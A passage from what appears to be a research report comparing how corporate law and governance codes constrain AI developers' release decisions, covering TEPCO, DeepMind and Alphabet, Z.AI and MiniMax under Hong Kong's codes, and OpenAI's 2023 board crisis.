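Hamabe prefers the District Court's ruling, but adds that the executives would have deserved to escape responsibility if nobody had told them about the risk. That would give executives a reason not to ask about risks. Delaware law partly addresses this problem. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the state's Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of an ice-cream maker over a deadly listeria outbreak, because the board allegedly had no system for monitoring food safety. But an AI developer's board that sets up a safety committee and reads its reports will usually have done enough to meet this duty, even if it then releases the model.

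Even the District Court's award would have been a weak deterrent. Split equally among four people, it came to more than 3 trillion yen each, and they could have paid only a tiny part of it. Suppose a director has $50 million and is certain to lose all of it after a disaster. A 0.1% chance of disaster then costs that director $50,000 on average, less than the $90,000 that someone with $10 million of shares would gain from the release. The real deterrent is smaller still, because the TEPCO shareholders waited ten years for a judgment that was then overturned.

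The size of the award also depended on a Japanese law that makes nuclear operators liable without limit, whether or not they are at fault. TEPCO therefore owed compensation to the disaster's victims, and shareholders could claim that loss from the directors. This compensation made up more than half of the award, judging by the breakdown in *News Watch*, the bulletin of the Japanese anti-nuclear group CNIC. TEPCO would probably have gone bankrupt without government support, but it was still liable for the full amount. AI has no equivalent law, so a derivative claim would cover only the developer's own losses, which may not include all the harm to the public.

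Hamabe thinks that more attention to stakeholders might have averted the disaster. That may be true, but TEPCO's shareholders would also have wanted the emergency power source if they had understood the danger. TEPCO is therefore better evidence that boards neglect unlikely dangers than that they knowingly sacrifice outsiders. In the release example, the safeguards are a bad investment for shareholders even when everyone agrees on the odds, so an AI developer's board could do both.

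### What codes change readily, and what they seldom change

The best evidence in favour of governance codes concerns board structure. The first UK code, in 1992, recommended at least three outside directors and different people as chairman and chief executive. Dahya, McConnell and Travlos (2002) found in *The Cadbury Committee, Corporate Performance, and Top Management Turnover* that chief executives left more often after the code came out, and that their departures became more closely linked to poor performance. The stronger link appeared mainly at companies that had adopted the recommendations. So a voluntary code can change a decision as important as whether to replace the chief executive, as well as how the company describes it in the annual report.

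However, shareholders wanted this change. They elect the directors, and they benefit when outside directors dismiss a failing chief executive but not when directors refuse a profitable release. The same board structure could still help with AI safety if the chance of disaster were above 1%. Release would then be a bad bet for shareholders too, and independent directors might stop a chief executive who was determined to go ahead.

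Codes also readily change what companies report, though unevenly. The FRC's reviews found fewer departures from the UK Code's provisions than in 2022, but limited reporting on internal controls.

Some scholars think stakeholder governance should be judged by its process as well as by who wins each decision. Jotwell, a site where law professors review new research, summarises one such argument, in which the process consists of consulting stakeholders, collecting information from them and reporting it to the board. *A Test of Stakeholder Governance* examines this process through interviews with top executives at large listed companies during the pandemic. All of the companies already had established stakeholder governance, so their executives had some reason to speak well of it.

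Better information could matter a great deal at an AI developer if, for example, safety staff convinced the board that the chance of disaster was 2% rather than 0.1%. But if they confirmed the 0.1% estimate, directors who cared only about shareholders would still release the model.

The ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's is a rare case of a company whose sellers bargained for a social mission. When Unilever bought it in 2000, the founders used the sale agreement to set up an independent board that would protect the mission under any later owner. Chatman says in *The Values Primacy Paradigm in Corporate Governance* that the arrangement held for two decades. The independent directors now allege in court that Unilever and Magnum, the ice-cream business it spun off, engineered their removal. The mission was protected by a contract and by directors whom the owner could not easily replace, not by a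 governance code. A similar board at an AI developer would face much more pressure, because a single decision to hold back a model could cost the owner billions of dollars.

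## Google DeepMind and Alphabet: what a stakeholder duty does inside a controlled group

Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, is headquartered in London. Section 172 requires the directors of its British company, DeepMind Technologies Limited, to have regard to the community when deciding what would benefit the company's shareholders. The directors publish a statement every year on how they did so.

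DeepMind Technologies Limited, the British company, is only part of the Google DeepMind laboratory. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and merged it with Google Brain, Google's own AI research team, in 2023. The combined laboratory builds the Gemini models, which Google sells. The British company does research under contract for other Alphabet companies, which provided all of its £1.3 billion turnover in 2024.

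### Three years of statements

DeepMind's section 172 statement for 2024 is in its *Directors' Report and Financial Statements*, which a director signed in July 2025. Alphabet also publishes the statement separately as *Directors' Duties under section 172 of the Companies Act*. The statement is fewer than 400 words long.

The directors write that the company has policies that "effectively identify, evaluate, manage and mitigate" its risks, but they don't describe any of those policies. Their only statement about employees is that other Alphabet companies employ the workforce. They address the community by repeating the company's mission and adding that the company takes part in the group's community and environmental initiatives. They never use the word "safety" or name a model, a test or a decision.

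Most of this text is the same every year. The table also draws on DeepMind's accounts for 2023 (*Directors' Report and Financial Statements*, 2024) and 2022 (*Directors' Report and Financial Statements*, 2023).

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission | "solve intelligence to advance science and benefit humanity" | "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity and improve billions of people's lives" | Same as 2023 |
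| Principal risks | Competition; changing laws, including Brexit | Competition; changing laws; keeping talent | Same as 2023 |
| Particular decisions in the section 172 statement | None | None | None |
| Catastrophic risk | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The directors changed almost nothing in the statement over these three years apart from the mission and the description of the business. For more on risk management, the 2024 version refers readers to "note 2" of the strategic report instead of "page 2", but the strategic report has no note 2. The directors had listed the principal risks on page 2, with a sentence about taking a "well-informed risk based approach" to competition.

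The principal risks do not include any danger that the company's research might pose to others, though the directors do worry that new laws could bring "new regulatory costs". By this reasoning, an AI safety law would count as a risk to the company, but the danger that prompted it would not.

Elsewhere in the accounts, the directors say they considered stakeholders in the company's "principal decisions", and refer readers to the review of the business. The only event in that review that looks like a major decision is the merger with Google Brain, which the directors say had no impact on the company's operations. That may well be accurate, since the merger put Google's main AI research teams under one chief executive, Demis Hassabis, while the British company went on selling research to the same group. The directors' statement also suggests that little of Google DeepMind's decision-making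 takes place in the British company.

The Financial Reporting Council's *Reporting on stakeholders, decisions and Section 172* notes growing calls for companies to explain how they consider stakeholders' perspectives when making key decisions. DeepMind's directors fall short of this, as did the directors of a trading subsidiary of Reckitt, a consumer goods group. In a similar statement, which Reckitt published in 2019, the subsidiary's directors explained that the group's strategy applied to it and shaped its activities.

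DeepMind's directors are much more precise when the law requires a number. In the 2024 accounts, they report 7,300 tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions from business travel and commuting. The company took an average of 43 days to pay an invoice in the first half of 2026, according to *Published reports* (2026), a filing on its supplier payment times. The directors cannot produce these figures by copying last year's text. A rule requiring them to report how many models the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, and how many had failed, would be similarly hard to satisfy with a stock paragraph.

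### Too small for a governance code

Large private companies in the UK must describe their governance arrangements and state which code they follow, if any. More than 500 of them now follow the Wates Principles, according to ICAEW's *Wates Corporate Governance Principles for large private companies* (2026). The six principles were published in 2018, and companies report against them on an apply-and-explain basis.

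DeepMind's accounts contain no statement of this kind, and the size thresholds explain why. In the Financial Reporting Council's *The Wates Corporate Governance Principles for Large Private Companies*, the requirement covers a private company that meets either or both of these tests:

- it has more than 2,000 employees
- its turnover exceeds £200 million and its balance sheet total exceeds £2 billion.

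KPMG (2018) confirms that subsidiaries of listed companies are covered if they are large enough. But DeepMind's workforce is on other companies' payrolls. The second test sets minimums for both turnover and total assets. DeepMind's turnover is more than six times the minimum, but its total assets at the end of 2024 were only £687 million, about a third of the amount required.

The company records its research spending as an expense each year, so the research does not build up as an asset in its accounts. Its equipment was worth just £176,000. A company can therefore do research for some of the world's most capable AI models and still be too small, by these measures, to need a governance code.

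DeepMind could adopt the Wates Principles voluntarily, but it would probably just publish another statement much like its current one. When the rules were new, the law firm Farrer & Co asked whether they would change private companies, which do not face public rejection at an annual meeting or a fall in the share price. DeepMind Technologies is in this position because it has no public shareholders.

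### One shareholder

DeepMind's founders no longer sit on the British company's board. Companies House, the UK's company registry, records that Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman left it on 24 January 2014, as part of the sale to Google. Jaan Tallinn, an investor who had co-founded a Cambridge research centre on threats to human survival, left with them.

The board's two members are now Kenneth Yi, an American attorney who joined on the day the founders left, and Valentine Bohan, a business executive based in Dublin. According to Companies House records, DeepMind Holdings Limited, another British company in the Alphabet group, has at least 75% of the votes and the right to appoint or remove directors. The records also list Yi as one of DeepMind Holdings' two directors.

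Section 172 does little to constrain this arrangement. The company's shareholders are other Alphabet companies, so whatever benefits Alphabet will nearly always satisfy the duty. If the directors did breach it, only those shareholders could bring a derivative claim, and they could also approve most breaches afterwards as long as the company was solvent.

UK law does not extend the duty to the people in charge of the group either. Someone whose instructions a board habitually follows can count as a "shadow director" and owe duties to the company, but under the Companies Act a parent company does not owe its subsidiary the general duties of a director merely because the subsidiary's board follows its instructions. Alphabet's own directors are subject to Delaware law, which has no equivalent of section 172 for ordinary corporations.

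The two British directors also seem far removed from decisions about releasing models. They write in the section 172 statement that management makes the company's day-to-day decisions and sends information on research collaborations and compliance to the Alphabet board, after which it is "shared with the Company's directors". Inside the laboratory, the body closest to release decisions is the Responsibility and Safety Council, which is an internal committee and not the British company's board. According to Google DeepMind (2025), the council monitors emerging risks and reviews ethics and safety assessments across teams.

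Suppose Yi and Bohan nevertheless learned about the model in the release example, with its 0.1% chance of a $10 trillion disaster, and thought it too dangerous. They could refuse to let the British company do any more work on it. DeepMind Holdings could then replace them, and Google could release the model in the meantime.

Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 shows that journalists and politicians have put pressure on the group without relying on section 172. Fortune reported in April that Google had not published a safety report for the model, in apparent violation of promises it had made to the US government and at international summits. When the report appeared, weeks after the release, an AI governance expert called it "meager". British lawmakers later accused the company of a breach of trust. Yi and Bohan's accounts for 2024, published in July 2025, included the usual section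 172 statement, but they had no duty to discuss a 2025 release in it.

### DeepMind's attempt to become independent

DeepMind's founders had tried for years to get a different structure. Parmy Olson gave the fullest early account in the *Wall Street Journal* in May 2021. Before Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the two companies signed an agreement that provided for an ethics board to supervise DeepMind's technology. According to one of Olson's sources, that board never met.

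By 2017, DeepMind's leaders were telling staff that it would become a "global interest company", a term with no legal status. They chose the name because they expected their technology to affect the whole world, and they argued that no single corporation should control AI that powerful.

In the negotiations with Google, DeepMind sought to become a company limited by guarantee, a form without shareholders that many British charities use. Alphabet would keep funding it and get an exclusive licence to its technology. In return, Alphabet would accept limits, such as not using the technology for weapons or surveillance. According to Olson, DeepMind registered new companies in 2019 in anticipation of the separation. DeepMind Holdings dates from that year, and Alphabet now controls the British board through it.

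Google ended the talks in April 2021. Hassabis told staff that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

The plan would have changed what section 172 required, because a company limited by guarantee can pursue a public purpose instead of its members' benefit. With no shareholder able to replace them, the directors could have withheld a dangerous model from Google to protect the public, even if that harmed Alphabet.

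However, the plan might not have prevented the release in the example. The limits that Olson describes concerned weapons and surveillance, not the careless release of an ordinary commercial product. Once Google had a model under its exclusive licence, the directors would have needed a further right to stop Google from selling it. They would also have depended on Alphabet for money, so Alphabet could have done them serious harm even without any votes.

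DeepMind needed a lot of money. Thomson's *Google Waives $1.5 Billion DeepMind Loan as AI Costs Mount* (2020) reports that the company lost £476.6 million in 2019 on revenue of £265.5 million, and that Google waived a £1.1 billion loan that year. According to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), an article about Sebastian Mallaby's book on Hassabis, Google's cash let DeepMind's scientists do speculative research with less worry about revenue. If DeepMind had been independent and had to raise the same sums from outside investors, it might have faced more commercial pressure.

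The proposed limits on military use would have mattered later. In February 2025, Google removed from its AI principles a promise not to pursue AI for weapons or surveillance. Alex Turner, a safety researcher who resigned from Google DeepMind in 2026, says he tried and failed to stop Google from agreeing to let the US Department of War use its models for almost any purpose. The founders had asked for similar limits when they sold the company but did not keep the power to enforce them.

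### What Alphabet itself has to lose

Belonging to a rich group does have one effect that favours caution. The company in the release example is worth $500 billion, so it can lose only a twentieth of the $10 trillion. Alphabet's market value first passed $4 trillion in January 2026. If a disaster would destroy all of that, the figures change considerably:

| | Company worth $500 billion | Company worth $4 trillion |
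|---|---|---|
| Average result of releasing the model as it stands | +$4.5 billion | +$1 billion |
| Average result with $1 billion of extra safeguards | +$3.9 billion | +$3.2 billion |
| Chance of disaster above which release is a bad bet for the company | 1% | 0.125% |

A $4 trillion company would buy the safeguards for its shareholders' sake alone, even if it had no stakeholder duty. It would still release the model, though, and releasing it without the safeguards would still leave society worse off on average.

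This holds only if the whole group would pay for the disaster. DeepMind Technologies had net assets of £556 million at the end of 2024, and victims who could sue only that company would recover almost none of their losses. Google sells the Gemini models itself, so it would have trouble confining the claims to its British subsidiary. Another group could more easily leave a dangerous activity in a company with few assets.

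### What Alphabet's shareholders can do

A comply-or-explain code relies on shareholders to punish a poor explanation by voting against the board or selling their shares. Alphabet does not report under such a code, but shareholder votes on AI at its annual meetings give some idea of how well this would work there.

Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold shares with ten votes each, which gives them about 51% of the votes although they own a much smaller part of the company. Other investors can put proposals on the ballot, but these are usually requests that the board may ignore even if they pass.

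Arjuna Capital, a small American investment firm, put nearly the same proposal to Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet. It asked each board for a yearly report on the risks that misinformation made or spread with generative AI poses to the company and to public welfare. The results are worth comparing because the three companies have very different voting structures. The last column assumes that the founders voted against the proposal.

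| Company | Date of vote | Founders' share of the votes | Support overall | Support among other shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | December 2023 | No controlling founder | About 21% | About 21% |
| Meta | May 2024 | Mark Zuckerberg, about 61% | About 17% | More than two-fifths |
| Alphabet | June 2024 | Page and Brin, about 51% | About 18% | More than a third |

Excluding the founders' shares, support was considerably higher at Meta and Alphabet than at Microsoft. Investors may have worried more about misinformation at the owners of Facebook and YouTube. Some may also have found it easy to support a proposal that could not pass. The founders' votes made a fairly popular proposal appear to have little support.

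Under the UK Code, a company should respond publicly when at least 20% of votes go against the board's recommendation. Of the three results, only Microsoft's would have reached that threshold. If Alphabet's founders opposed a proposal, it would need more than 40% of the other votes to reach 20% overall. A British-style code would therefore be weakest at the companies where outside shareholders already have the least power.

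Obstacles remain even without founder control. At Microsoft, where no founder could outvote the other shareholders, nearly four-fifths of the votes went against the proposal. Many large investors probably thought that Microsoft's existing reports were good enough, or that misinformation would not affect its profits much. Either way, they would have put little pressure on a company that gave a thin explanation.

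Another proposal at Alphabet's 2024 meeting was more directly relevant to the release decision. Trillium, an investment firm focused on social and environmental issues, proposed that the charter of the board's audit committee make the committee responsible for overseeing Alphabet's AI work and the company's compliance with its own AI principles. The proposal got less than a tenth of the votes. So even among shareholders other than the founders, far fewer voted to give the board a clear duty to oversee AI than for a report on misinformation.

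None of these proposals was about mass casualties or loss of control. A proposal about those risks might win more support from pension funds and index funds because they invest so widely. It might also win less support, since many investors consider the danger remote.

Shareholders can now be less sure of getting such a proposal onto the ballot. Companies that want to exclude a proposal have traditionally asked the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission whether they would object. In November 2025, the staff announced that they would stop giving their views on most of these requests until the end of September 2026, which left companies freer to decide for themselves what to exclude.

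Alphabet's outside shareholders have also tried to change the voting system through a proposal to give every share one vote. It has repeatedly won around 30% of all votes, or about three-fifths of the votes the founders do not hold. The founders' shares carry extra votes, which are enough to defeat the proposal every year.

The same votes would protect Page and Brin if they wanted to hold back a dangerous model. No bidder could buy the company against their wishes, and disappointed investors could not replace the board. They could give up the expected $1 billion, or much more, and face only complaints and a lower share price. But no code or statute requires them to hold the model back, and outside shareholders could not force them to.

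## Z.AI and MiniMax: AI developers that report under Hong Kong's governance code

Z.AI and MiniMax, two Chinese companies that train general-purpose AI models, listed in Hong Kong on 8 and 9 January 2026 respectively. They must now report every year under Hong Kong's comply-or-explain governance code and a second code on environmental and social matters, whereas Alphabet has no governance code to report against. Tencent and Alibaba also report under both Hong Kong codes, but AI is almost the whole business at Z.AI and MiniMax, so their directors' reports should be mostly about AI.

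### The two Hong Kong codes

The Corporate Governance Code is part of the stock exchange's Listing Rules. Under the Code, the board decides how much risk the company should take to meet its objectives, and the Code sets no limit on that risk. The board also reviews at least once a year whether risk management and internal controls are working. As under the UK Code, this review covers operational controls as well as financial ones.

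The code provides less for outsiders. It says the board should maintain a dialogue with shareholders, and that staff, customers and suppliers should have a confidential way to report suspected wrongdoing to the audit committee. It provides no such channel for members of the public who have no dealings with the company.

Under the Environmental, Social and Governance Reporting Code, companies publish a yearly report on matters such as emissions, working conditions, suppliers and bribery, mostly on a comply-or-explain basis. An appendix to Z.AI's *Environmental, Social and Governance Report* (2026) reprints the code's headings and provisions. The heading closest to AI safety is "product responsibility", under which a company describes its policies on health and safety, advertising, labelling and privacy, and gives the percentage of its products that it recalled for safety reasons. A company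 also describes how it learns about the needs of the communities "where the issuer operates", but a pathogen made with a model's help would spread beyond those communities.

The reporting code has a separate part on climate change, with headings for governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets, but no equivalent part on AI.

### MiniMax's annual report

MiniMax is a small company, with 415 full-time employees and revenue of $79 million in 2025. Its directors say in the *Annual Report 2025* that the company aims to advance AI towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

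The governance code did not apply to MiniMax in 2025 because the company had not yet listed. The board still reported on the months that followed and declared one departure from the code. Provision C.2.1 says that different people should serve as chairman and chief executive, but MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, holds both posts and is also chief technology officer. The board says this arrangement ensures "consistent leadership" and better strategic planning, will not impair the balance of power, and lets the company make decisions "promptly and effectively".

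Many other Hong Kong companies explain the same departure from the code in nearly the same words. Having one person as both chairman and chief executive may well be sensible at a start-up. But at an AI developer, a separate chairman would be the obvious person to slow down a chief executive who was rushing to release a model, and MiniMax's board counts speed as an advantage.

Yan has a 25.22% economic interest in the company but 71.49% of the votes, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. As at Alphabet, other shareholders cannot outvote him on most matters. But *Definitions*, a chapter of MiniMax's listing document, lists five kinds of decision on which every share has only one vote. They include appointing or removing an independent director and changing the company's constitution.

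Outside investors could therefore put a safety expert on MiniMax's board as an independent director even if Yan objected. Alphabet's outside investors could not do this if its founders objected. Writing a safety mission into MiniMax's constitution would be much harder, because Cayman Islands law, which governs the company, normally requires a two-thirds majority to change it. If every shareholder voted and Yan opposed the change, the holders of about nine-tenths of the other shares would have to support it.

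Holders of a tenth of the shares can also call a shareholders' meeting and add resolutions to its agenda. Alibaba, which builds competing models, owns about 12.6% of MiniMax and could do this alone. The one-vote rule comes from the Listing Rules chapter on companies with unequal voting rights, not from the governance code.

MiniMax's board has nine members. Four are executives, including the heads of its research on language models and on visual models. One director comes from Alibaba and another from the games company miHoYo. The three independent directors are a former investment banker, an accounting professor and a theoretical physicist. This board should understand a new model better than most boards would, but two of the directors who would judge a model's safety might also have led the team that built it.

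### How MiniMax describes its risks

MiniMax's directors list five principal risks: financial losses, competition, lawsuits over intellectual property, research spending that does not pay off, and misuse, by the company or by others. They say misuse could harm the company's reputation, its business and society's acceptance of AI models. They do not mention deaths, even though misuse could include using a model to kill thousands of people.

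The section on risk management covers six areas:

- content
- information security
- legal compliance
- financial reporting
- internal controls
- staff.

MiniMax monitors its models' output around the clock for illegal, unethical or inappropriate material. The directors also mention risk procedures for "sales and leasing", an odd item for an AI company, which suggests part of the text came from a template. They conclude that the controls are effective and adequate, and say they know of no material defect.

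In its sustainability report, MiniMax identifies 24 material issues, including product responsibility, information security, waste management and responsible marketing, but not AI safety. MiniMax chose the issues for their effect on its own long-term development. The governance, risk and sustainability sections do not mention catastrophic misuse or loss of control of a model.

The directors consider climate risks over periods of up to five years, five to ten years, and more than ten years, and describe what the company will do about extreme weather. They set no such periods for considering the dangers of AGI, which the company is trying to build.

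MiniMax also presents openly publishing its models as a form of community investment. This is partly reasonable, since free models help small developers. But the directors discuss only the benefits and do not mention that a company cannot recall published weights.

The whistleblowing policy may be the most useful part of the report for AI safety. Employees can report a problem anonymously, and can go straight to the chairman of the audit committee if their managers have a conflict of interest. MiniMax prohibits retaliation and says that confidentiality agreements do not stop anyone from going to a regulator. The policy covers financial, compliance "and other matters", so a researcher could probably use it to report that managers had ignored a failed safety test.

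### Z.AI's environmental and social report

Z.AI grew out of a research group at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Its board approved the company's first environmental and social report in March 2026. In it, the company plots 22 material topics on a matrix, with their importance to the economy, society and the environment on one axis and their financial importance to Z.AI on the other. This is a broader test than MiniMax's, because a topic can be material even if it costs the company nothing.

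Biodiversity and water management are separate topics among the 22, but a single topic, "Science and Technology Ethics and AI Security", covers everything from biased training data to cyberattacks. A reader therefore can't tell how much weight Z.AI gives to the worst outcomes.

Z.AI names "communities and the public" as one of six stakeholder groups. Its channels for reaching this group are charitable activities, volunteering, social media and industry forums on public welfare. These may create goodwill, but none is designed to find out what risks the public would accept from a new model.

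Z.AI's Science and Technology Ethics (Review) Committee is more directly connected to the release decision, because it reviews models before development and again before launch. It also oversees them until the company retires them. If the committee can refuse approval, it has a power that no governance code in the earlier sections gives to anyone. But Z.AI does not disclose who sits on the committee, whether any members are from outside the company, how many models the committee reviewed in 2025 or whether it rejected any.

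Most of the safeguards Z.AI describes concern what its models may say. They include a database of more than 500,000 sensitive terms, extra weight for mainstream media in the training data, and instructions for data labellers based on "core socialist values". A few cover how people use the technology. The company filters requests to stop people from using its models for cyberattacks, terrorist content or other acts that endanger public security, and it prohibits the use of its technology in lethal autonomous weapons.

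The company sorts its business risks into market, credit, operational, compliance and strategic risks. The report does not mention catastrophic risk or the possibility that people might lose control of a model. The filters would still reduce some catastrophic risks, but the report contains no information about how well they work.

Z.AI marks the provision on product recalls "not applicable due to lack of relevance to main businesses". The exchange presumably wrote the provision with toys and food in mind, but one of the most important questions about an AI developer is whether it could withdraw a dangerous model. Z.AI makes the weights of some models public, which makes those models hard to withdraw.

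### What the newest models can do

Z.AI's report covered 2025. By the end of August 2026, when it published its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), the company's models had become much more capable. Z.AI scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a hacking benchmark, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It ranked third on ExploitGym, another hacking benchmark, behind those two models.

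Working with outside security teams, Z.AI had also found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, including operating systems and web browsers. It rated 1,097 of them as medium or high severity, and the oldest had gone unnoticed for more than 20 years. The company reports the flaws so that others can fix them, but anyone with unrestricted use of the same ability could attack the software.

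Z.AI also says it aims for recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps to build a better one. Its GLM-5.3 model has already helped engineers speed up the software that runs its models, and models create some of the environments in which the company trains their successors. Many engineers still work on this process, but the company wants to automate more of it. It promises that people will continue to judge the risks, with help from outside institutions.

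The company gives only verified security researchers access to the most sensitive abilities. Before it publishes a model's weights, it hardens the model against misuse and invites professional teams to assess what the model can do in high-risk tasks. It writes that the balance between releasing abilities and limiting risk is "judged by external parties, not by the Company itself", but it doesn't name these parties or explain whether they could stop a release. Restricting access works much better for a model that stays on the company's servers than for one that anyone can download and modify.

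This account is far more informative about dangerous abilities than the environmental and social report, although neither Hong Kong code called for it. It appears in the part of the results where managers describe the business to investors, and they had a commercial reason to promote hacking scores. The principal risks in the same document are all risks to the company, including the risk that AGI, which is at an early stage, may not be achieved.

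### Chinese AI rules and the exchange's rules

Z.AI and MiniMax would need to do much of what they report about safety even if they weren't listed on a stock market. China's rules on ethics review, in force since December 2023, require organisations whose AI research involves sensitive ethical questions to set up a "science and technology ethics (review) committee", the name Z.AI uses. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, also from 2023, require companies that offer such services to the public to respect core socialist values, use lawful training data, give labellers clear rules and handle complaints. Services that could influence public opinion also need a security assessment. These rules apply to private developers too, including Moonshot.

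| Measure | Where it mainly comes from |
|---|---|
| Ethics committee that reviews models (Z.AI) | Chinese rules on ethics review |
| Filters for forbidden content, screening of training data | Chinese rules on generative AI |
| Legal review and official approvals before launch (MiniMax) | Chinese AI and internet regulation |
| Yearly review of risk management | Hong Kong's governance code |
| Explanation for combining chairman and chief executive | Hong Kong's governance code |
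| Lists of material topics and stakeholders | Hong Kong's reporting code |
| Restricted access to hacking abilities, outside assessment before publishing weights (Z.AI) | Apparently the company's own choice |

The measures that could change a release decision come from Chinese regulation or from the company itself, and the exchange's rules mainly led to descriptions of them. Z.AI has not yet put in place some of what the rules prompted. It "plans" to adopt an environmental and social policy and set up a working group to carry it out.

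The stronger set of rules does not necessarily address the more serious danger, because Chinese regulators want to control what models say about politics at least as much as they want to prevent mass casualties, and a filter built for censorship may do little against a skilled attacker. Reporting under the code could have revealed such a gap if it had covered which harms companies' filters are meant to prevent and how often those filters fail.

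### Chinese company law

Z.AI is a Chinese joint-stock company, so it is directly subject to China's Company Law, the current version of which took effect in July 2024. Article 20 requires companies to fully consider the interests of employees, consumers and other stakeholders, as well as public interests such as environmental protection. Unlike the UK's section 172, it does not tie those interests to the benefit of shareholders, which makes it closer to King V's stakeholder-inclusive approach, although it is a statute. Article 20 sets no penalty for a company that considers the public interest but then acts against it.

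Article 191 is more useful to victims. If a director or senior executive harms someone while doing their job, the company must pay compensation, and so must the individual if they acted deliberately or with gross negligence. Unlike ClientEarth in its claim against Shell's directors, victims don't have to argue that the director harmed the company. If Z.AI's directors released the model from the release example after reading about the 0.1% chance of disaster and rejecting affordable safeguards, a court might find them grossly negligent. But like a liquidator's claim in the UK, the victims' claim would come after the disaster and recover very little.

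Shareholders can also bring a derivative claim, but in a joint-stock company they must have held at least 1% of the shares for 180 days in a row, so a charity with a few shares could not bring one.

MiniMax's parent company is subject to Cayman law, and only its Chinese subsidiaries come under the Company Law. Z.AI and MiniMax therefore owe the public different duties, although they listed a day apart and both operate mainly in China. Both report under the Hong Kong codes.

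### The release decision at a small company

MiniMax is smaller than the company in the release example, so it has even less to lose from a disaster. At the price investors paid in January, it was worth about $6.6 billion. Suppose that a new model would earn it $50 million, with the same 0.1% chance of a $10 trillion disaster. The company's expected loss would be only $6.6 million, so its shareholders would expect to gain from release unless the chance of disaster exceeded about 0.75%. Society would expect to lose if the chance exceeded 0.0005%. The shareholders' threshold is about 1,500 times society's, compared with 20 times in the original example.

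MiniMax also could not afford the $1 billion of extra safeguards, since it had only $1.05 billion in cash and financial investments at the end of 2025. It would have to find cheaper safeguards or withhold the model.

Neither Hong Kong code would require the board to do either of these things. MiniMax's board reserves significant operational matters for itself, which could include a release, but it does not mention releases. As under King V and the UK Code, the directors could accept the risk, describe the company's controls as effective and publish no figures. The exchange could act if a report were missing or false, but it could not act just because the directors' decision was reckless.

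### What readers can compare

The best argument for the codes is that they produce comparable statements every year from companies that might otherwise publish only what suited them. A version of AI safety is among Z.AI's 22 issues but missing from MiniMax's 24, and a reader can already ask MiniMax why. If Z.AI drops its ban on autonomous weapons, as Google dropped a similar promise in 2025, the change will show up in a document that the board approved. The companies also have a reason to be careful about what they claim, because false statements could bring action from the exchange or Hong Kong's securities regulator.

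The climate disclosures support this argument. Both companies analysed climate risk because the exchange asked for it in detail, and MiniMax set a target for cutting its emissions relative to its revenue. The exchange could ask in the same way for the results of tests for dangerous capabilities and the name of the outside assessor. Z.AI seems to have some of this information already.

Even simple figures need checking, though. Z.AI's report gives the turnover rate for employees under 30 as 28.52% in one part and 20.40% in another.

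There has been only one reporting season, covering a year in which neither company was listed, so it is too early to tell whether the directors will add detail or repeat themselves, as DeepMind's directors did for three years. The reports for 2026, due by the end of April 2027, will be the first to cover Z.AI's hacking results and its work towards recursive self-improvement. Z.AI could describe both under "technological innovation" without discussing the danger to anyone else.

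## OpenAI: a public mission written into the company's constitution

Hong Kong's codes let the directors of Z.AI and MiniMax put shareholders first, but OpenAI's certificate of incorporation says that its directors may consider only the company's mission on questions of safety and security. That mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors, and one of the foundation's committees can stop the release of a model.

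No governance code in the earlier sections goes this far. OpenAI once had an even stricter arrangement, but its staff and largest supplier defeated it over five days in November 2023.

### The crisis of November 2023

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and several others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit with no shareholders. By 2019, its leaders had decided that donations would not pay for frontier models, so they created a for-profit subsidiary and capped what its investors could earn. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. According to *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development* (Frazier, 2025), every investor and employee saw an operating agreement under which the duty to the mission would "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit".

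On 17 November 2023, that board dismissed Altman as chief executive. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) gives a day-by-day account. The directors said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later said the board had wanted to make OpenAI more able to achieve its mission.

By the next day, investors and employees were pressing for Altman's return. On 20 November, Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to run a new AI laboratory. Nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees signed a letter that day, threatening to follow them unless the directors reinstated both men and resigned. Fried and Reiter put the number at 700 out of 770 in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. Altman returned on 22 November, with a new board that kept only one of the directors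 who had dismissed him.

Shareholders could not have voted these directors out, and the directors had no duty to make a profit. They gave way because the company could not have pursued its mission without staff.

### Staff and suppliers with a share of the profits

Hart and Zingales's theory of amoral drift, described in the first section, concerns listed companies whose boards fear a takeover. OpenAI had no listed shares and no bidder. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that the pressure on OpenAI came instead from "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers with a large stake in its future profits.

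OpenAI's employees had a large financial stake in the company. A share sale that closed in February 2024 let them sell at an $80 billion valuation, up from $29 billion a year earlier. After Altman's dismissal, outside investors began to withdraw from deals to buy employees' shares and considered valuing the company's equity at zero. In most industries, employees also have a reason to prefer caution, because a failed gamble could cost them their jobs. That reason was weaker at OpenAI, because its researchers could find new jobs almost at once and Microsoft had promised to employ all of them.

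Microsoft invested in OpenAI and also supplied its computers. Altman had once said that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers. OpenAI's staff and Microsoft could close the company down, which gave them more power than an unhappy shareholder who can only sell.

The chapter presents this as speculation, and the staff may have had other motives. In their letter, they accused the directors of incompetence and of undermining the mission, and they rejected the idea that OpenAI was moving too fast to be safe. Even people without shares might have signed it after such an abrupt and poorly explained dismissal. The staff's financial interests and stated principles both gave them reason to sign, so nobody can tell how much each mattered.

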